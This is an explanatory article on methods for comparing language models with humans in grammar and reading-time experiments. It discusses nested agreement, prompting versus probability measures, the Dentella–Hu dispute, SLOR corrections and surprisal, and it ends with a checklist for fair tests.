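| Human-scale learning | Meet one of the other standards after training on no more than about 100 million words |

A model that judges all of them correctly meets the first standard but not the second. If it was trained on trillions of words, it also fails the third. The networks trained on transcripts of speech to children received no more language than a child hears, but they formed questions by the wrong rule. Some linguists care most about the amount of data. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, call children's ability to learn from so little "the central mystery of language learning".

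The second standard is harder to apply when people disagree. Of Dentella and colleagues' participants, 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key counts as ungrammatical. A model that always rejected such sentences would agree with a randomly chosen participant 57% of the time. Two randomly chosen participants would agree with each other less often:

0.43² + 0.57² ≈ 0.51

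A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another while showing none of their variation. A test of human-likeness therefore has to compare the model's answers with the full distribution of human answers.

### Practice before the test

Verb agreement gets difficult when one clause sits inside another. In "The doctors that the bicyclist by the trees visits are old", the verb "visits" has to agree with "bicyclist", although the other two nouns are plural. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested eight Transformers on sentences of this kind. The models were nearly perfect when the inner verb came right after its subject. When a phrase like "by the trees" separated the two, the models did worse than chance if the inner subject was singular and the other nouns were plural.

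People tested in an earlier experiment had done better than the models, but Lampinen (2024) points out in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that they first completed 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence in the test, and were told after each trial whether they had been right. The models got no instructions or examples.

Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Without examples, it also did worse than chance in two of the difficult conditions. He then put two correct sentences in front of each test item, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". With these, the model made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight sentences its error rate was below 10% throughout. A version with 7 billion weights also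 did better than people.

Two sentences can't have taught the model much grammar. Even prompts without nested sentences brought its errors in the hardest condition well below those of people. Lampinen's explanation is that a model trained on the web has learned to continue many kinds of text, including careless forum posts and jokes that depend on bad grammar, so a few correct sentences make careful English a more likely continuation. He compares testing a model without context to "shouting the question at a stranger on the street".

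He also reanalysed the human data. When people first saw the hardest sentences after practice, they were not clearly better than chance. They seemed to improve with further exposure, but only 55 people finished the experiment, each saw the hardest type five times, and the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

These results contradict the claim that Transformers handle nested sentences less reliably than people. But the models made far fewer errors than people, so the results don't show that the models are human-like. The comparison is still imperfect, because the people read Italian and looked for mistakes anywhere in the sentence, while the models read English and chose between two verb forms. Lampinen leaves open whether a model could learn these structures from the amount of language a person encounters.

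In other comparisons, the models have had more training on the task than the people. Linzen calls comparisons between fine-tuned models and human annotators arguably unfair, because the models are trained on hundreds of thousands of examples and the annotators aren't. At ten seconds each, 400,000 examples would take a person more than 1,100 hours, or over six months of full-time work. A person with that much practice might well also notice that "not" usually goes with "contradiction".

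A model trained on one half of a data set may beat annotators on the other half only because it has learned more about that data set. Reducing the model's practice is much easier than increasing the person's, so the practical solution is to give the model a short prompt with the same examples that people see. This doesn't make their experience equal, because the model's earlier training may have included many similar tasks.

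### Asking a question or measuring a probability

Researchers can test whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. They can also quote those words in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second method also depends on the model's ability to interpret the question and report its own predictions.

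Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with measuring probabilities directly and found that the two methods often gave different results. They tested six models, the largest from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence and deciding whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview. To test grammar, they used 735 minimal pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

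Measuring probabilities directly gave the best performance, with a few exceptions on the other tasks. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the model's answers matched its own probabilities. Models also did better when asked to choose the better of two sentences than when asked whether a single sentence was good English. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

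They compare this to linguists' distinction between *competence*, what a speaker knows, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. In their proposal, a model's sentence probabilities correspond to its competence and its answers to questions to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected the distinction for language models, arguing that more time helps people correct their mistakes but doesn't help a model. That reasonably described the models of 2023, but current reasoning models do use extra time to check their answers, so the argument is now much weaker.

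Hu and Levy tested models that are now several years old, and gave them no worked examples. Direct measurement is also often impossible, because outsiders can only ask questions of many of the strongest models. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities needed for direct measurement of one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Eighty sentences and opposite conclusions

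In 2023 and 2024, two groups published papers in the journal *PNAS* that drew opposite conclusions from the same 80 sentences. Dentella and colleagues chose eight grammatical phenomena and used five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked three OpenAI models whether each sentence was "grammatically correct in English" and repeated every question ten times, which gave 2,400 answers. Eighty people judged the same sentences, ten people for each phenomenon.

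Davinci2 was right 59.0% of the time, davinci3 55.6% and ChatGPT 57.0%. The models also strongly tended to answer "yes", which made up 89.1% of davinci3's answers. These figures imply that davinci3 accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. People were much better at rejecting the ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers to them less often. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not recognise the limits of English grammar as people do.

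The changing answers are weak evidence for this because the researchers used the default settings. With those settings, such a model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary even if its probabilities don't.

Hu and colleagues replied that the test measured whether the models understood the phrase "grammatically correct" as well as whether they had learned the grammar. They wrote a partner for each sentence, differing only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two. On this measure, davinci2 and davinci3 scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except the nested sentences like the one about the trophy. The lower a sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability) relative to its partner's, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

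In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Dentella's group objected that this held people and models to different standards, because people had judged one sentence at a time and the models now needed two. The group argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They looked for the best cut-off in Hu and colleagues' data.

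| How the answer is obtained | davinci2 | davinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question about one sentence | 59% | 56% |
| Best cut-off on the probability of one sentence | 60% | 58% |
| Higher probability within a minimal pair | At or near 100% on seven of eight phenomena | At or near 100% on seven of eight phenomena |

The same researchers extended this analysis in a longer article, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024). For 13 other models, the best cut-off was right only 55% to 61% of the time, both on the 80 sentences and on BLiMP.

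But a cut-off is a poor test of grammatical knowledge, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its words and length. In an example from Futrell (2026), GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower. Any cut-off that accepts the grammatical sentence also accepts the ungrammatical one. Even a model that had learned English grammar perfectly would fail this test, because snails are mentioned more often than crustaceans. Minimal pairs are designed to avoid this problem.

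Leivada and colleagues anticipated this reply and answered that a model that needs a comparison already differs from people, who can judge a sentence alone. That is a fair point about judgement, but it doesn't show that the models haven't learned the grammar. They also object that models may assign higher probability to grammatical sentences simply because such sentences are more common on the web. The 80 sentences can't rule this out. Experiments that remove a construction from the training data are better suited to testing it.

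Hu and colleagues also gave the models the same single-sentence instructions as the human participants, who had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct". Davinci2 and davinci3 still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the answer key more often than people did. Leivada and colleagues suspected that these newer models might have seen the sentences, which were online by then.

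Leivada and colleagues also disputed the scoring of the older models. One model, which was supposed to answer C or N, replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues had counted this as the correct answer C. When Leivada and colleagues counted all such replies as wrong, people were again more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3.

Both groups' data show that the two davinci models were bad at answering questions about grammar, but the minimal pairs show that they had learned a good deal of it. By the time of GPT-4, models could also answer the questions. Leivada and colleagues rightly add that beating people isn't the same as being human-like. But the answer key can't show whether a model is human-like, since many of the people disagreed with it. For example, one group of participants accepted all the sentences with "themselves" as a singular pronoun, which is normal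 in their English. The correlations with human answers are more relevant, though it would be fairer still to show people the same pairs and ask them to choose.

### Correcting for length and rare words

Minimal pairs don't help a researcher who wants to compare a model with people's ratings of many unrelated sentences. People mostly ignore a sentence's length and the rarity of its words when they rate how natural it sounds, but both lower its probability. The usual correction is SLOR, the score that Misra and Mahowald used for "a beautiful five days". It corrects every model by the same amount. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, instead estimate the right amount for each model from human ratings:

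score = (p − β × u + γ) / ℓ

Here p is the log probability the model gives the sentence, u is the log probability based on word frequencies alone, and ℓ is the length in tokens. With β at 1 and γ at 0, this is SLOR. A lower β corrects less for rare words, and a positive γ raises the scores of short sentences.

An invented example shows how much the correction matters. People rate two ten-token sentences as equally natural, but one uses common words (p = −40, u = −60) and the other rare ones (p = −55, u = −80).

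| Score | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability per token | −4.0 | −5.5 |
| SLOR | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| β = 0.75, γ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model seems to prefer the common words without a correction and the rare ones with SLOR. Only the last row matches people, though the model's probabilities are the same in all three rows.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested their score on 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, using two families of models with up to 30 billion weights. SLOR corrected too much for both length and word frequency in every model. For the two models that gained most, the new score raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.17 over SLOR and by 0.33 over uncorrected probabilities. Their figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.49 with SLOR and 0.66 with the new score. That is still clearly below the 0.86 correlation between the ratings of two random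 halves of the human group. Larger models needed less correction for rare words because they were better at predicting them from context.

A researcher who used SLOR would therefore have underestimated how closely these models match people, especially the larger models. SLOR could also have slightly favoured the right answer in Misra and Mahowald's test, because it scores short sentences too low and three of the four spoiled versions were a word shorter than the good one. This bias wouldn't explain the difference between their filtered and unfiltered models, which they scored in the same way.

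Tjuatja and colleagues always tested the score on sentences they hadn't used to fit it, so the improvement isn't just overfitting. But because the correction is fitted to human ratings, it can remove part of a fault, such as oversensitivity to rare words, before anyone compares the model with people. This is reasonable for studying what grammar the model has learned, but not for testing whether its raw predictions resemble a person's.

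### Does language follow exact rules?

All of this assumes that the test has sensible answers. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that many tests are based on the wrong idea of language. In their view, speakers learn a huge network of *constructions*, which are patterns that pair a form with a meaning or use, rather than general rules that combine words without regard to meaning and context. Many constructions accept only certain words. One of these is "*period of time* ago", which speakers can stretch to "three rest stops ago". Listeners then understand the rest stops as a measure of time.

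If Weissweiler and colleagues are right, a model that breaks a rule may be behaving like a person. Lake and Baroni assumed that anyone who learns the verb "dax" will understand "dax twice". Weissweiler and colleagues accept this for the narrow set of commands in SCAN but point out that "twice" is less regular in English: to "think twice" is to hesitate, and to "work twice as hard" doesn't mean working on two occasions. In COGS, a model that has seen "Jane gave the cake to John" is expected to handle "Jane gave John the cake" as well, but speakers choose between these forms according to the verb, the context and their dialect.

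They have a similar objection to natural language inference tests. In logic, "The boy is depressed" and "The boy is not depressed" contradict each other. Someone who heard both from the same speaker would probably look for an interpretation that makes sense, such as that the boy is sad at the moment but not clinically depressed. A model that did the same would be scored as wrong.

This is a good argument against treating every answer key as a description of human behaviour, but some items have answers that no speaker disputes. "The detective followed the suspect" doesn't entail "The suspect followed the detective", and it is hard to think of a context, dialect or idiom that would change this. BERT often got such pairs wrong. People were far from perfect on HANS, but they didn't share BERT's strong tendency to answer "entailment".

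One of Weissweiler and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. They note that "love" means something different in "Mosquitoes love the girl" and "The girl loves mosquitoes", so its meaning depends on the other words. That is true, but we can notice the difference only because we know from the word order who loves whom. They also accept that some constructions may behave just like rules, so the disagreement is about how much of language does. A test author can avoid this disagreement by choosing items on which speakers agree.

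The test's author has to check that speakers do agree, because experts' intuitions can mislead. The sentence about the trophy breaks a rule of English, yet people did no better than chance on sentences like it. To defend a model's departure from a rule as human-like, one has to show that people make the same departure on the same items, not merely that they depart from rules too. For example, the network that failed on "jump twice" had never encountered "think twice", so English idioms can't explain its mistake.

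### Models that predict too well

Linzen (2020) complained that language models made mistakes people would rarely make. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) describe nearly the opposite problem: models now predict text too well to serve as models of a human reader.

People read predictable words faster. Researchers measure how unpredictable a word is by its *surprisal*:

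surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Researchers check how well a model's surprisals account for the time people spend reading each word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. Among more recent and more powerful models, those that predict text better fit reading times worse.

Oh and Linzen attribute this partly to how much the models have memorised. Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 90% after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a surprisal of about 0.15 bits. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born might give it one chance in a thousand, or about 10 bits, and will slow down at a word that the model predicts easily. Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, 150,000 times the 100 million that a child might hear.

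People stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb, but language models predict only mild difficulty with such sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes this mismatch as systematic. One cause it proposes is that a Transformer has almost perfect access to the earlier words of a text. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they lose track of the subject, but Transformers make this mistake much less often.

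Oh and Linzen acknowledge that the evidence for their two causes is preliminary and mostly correlational. The models may instead have already seen the texts used in the reading experiments. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler found relatively little overlap between five sets of these texts and two pretraining corpora, so this is probably not the main reason. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times depend on simple statistics about short word sequences, while the best models have learned more complex ones.

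Researchers also disagree about whether larger models predict reading data worse than smaller ones do. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, start from recent work in which larger models predicted reading data better. They find that larger models' predictions are also closer in meaning to the words people supply when completing a sentence, though even the best models give those words too little probability.

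Language models' predictions seem to fit human reading times better when the models have fewer advantages over people. Oh and Linzen cite studies in which limiting a model's access to earlier words improved the fit. In another study, the fit was best after about two billion tokens of training, which is far less than usual but still about 20 times what a child hears. Oh and Linzen recommend smaller training sets, architectures that forget, and new experiments that measure what readers know and remember.

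None of this shows that the models have learned a different grammar. A reader who had the same agreement rule as everyone else but a perfect memory would also make fewer mistakes than other people on sentences like "The keys on the table is rusty". To find out whether memory explains the difference, researchers could limit a model's memory and see whether it then makes mistakes on the same sentences as people.

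### What to decide before the test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model handles agreement in phrases like "the keys to the cabinet" as English speakers do. The same model could pass or fail depending on choices that the researcher might otherwise make after seeing the results. A fair comparison fixes these in advance:

1. **The standard.** If the question is whether the model is correct, no errors is the best possible result. If the question is whether it is human-like, no errors is a mismatch, because people make some.
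2. **The practice.** People and the model get the same instructions and examples. Lampinen adds that if the experimenters improved the human instructions through pilot studies, they may need to put similar effort into the prompt.
3. **The question.** Both choose between two verbs, or both judge whole sentences. Where probabilities are available, the researcher can report them as a separate measure.
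4. **The scoring.** This includes any correction for length and word frequency, and a rule for replies like "I will be meeting with John and Karen C".
5. **The exclusions.** Dentella and colleagues left out 14 people who had failed checks such as rejecting "Red is new door the". Such exclusions are normal, but they make the remaining people look more reliable, so the model should face the same checks.
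6. **The size of a real difference.** Two groups of people will not give identical answers either. The model differs from people only if it is further from them, sentence by sentence, than one group is from another.
7. **The training data.** A claim that the model *learns* as people do also needs a limit on how much text it has seen. With a limit of 100 million words, the test would have to use a model trained for the purpose, because leading models have seen far more.
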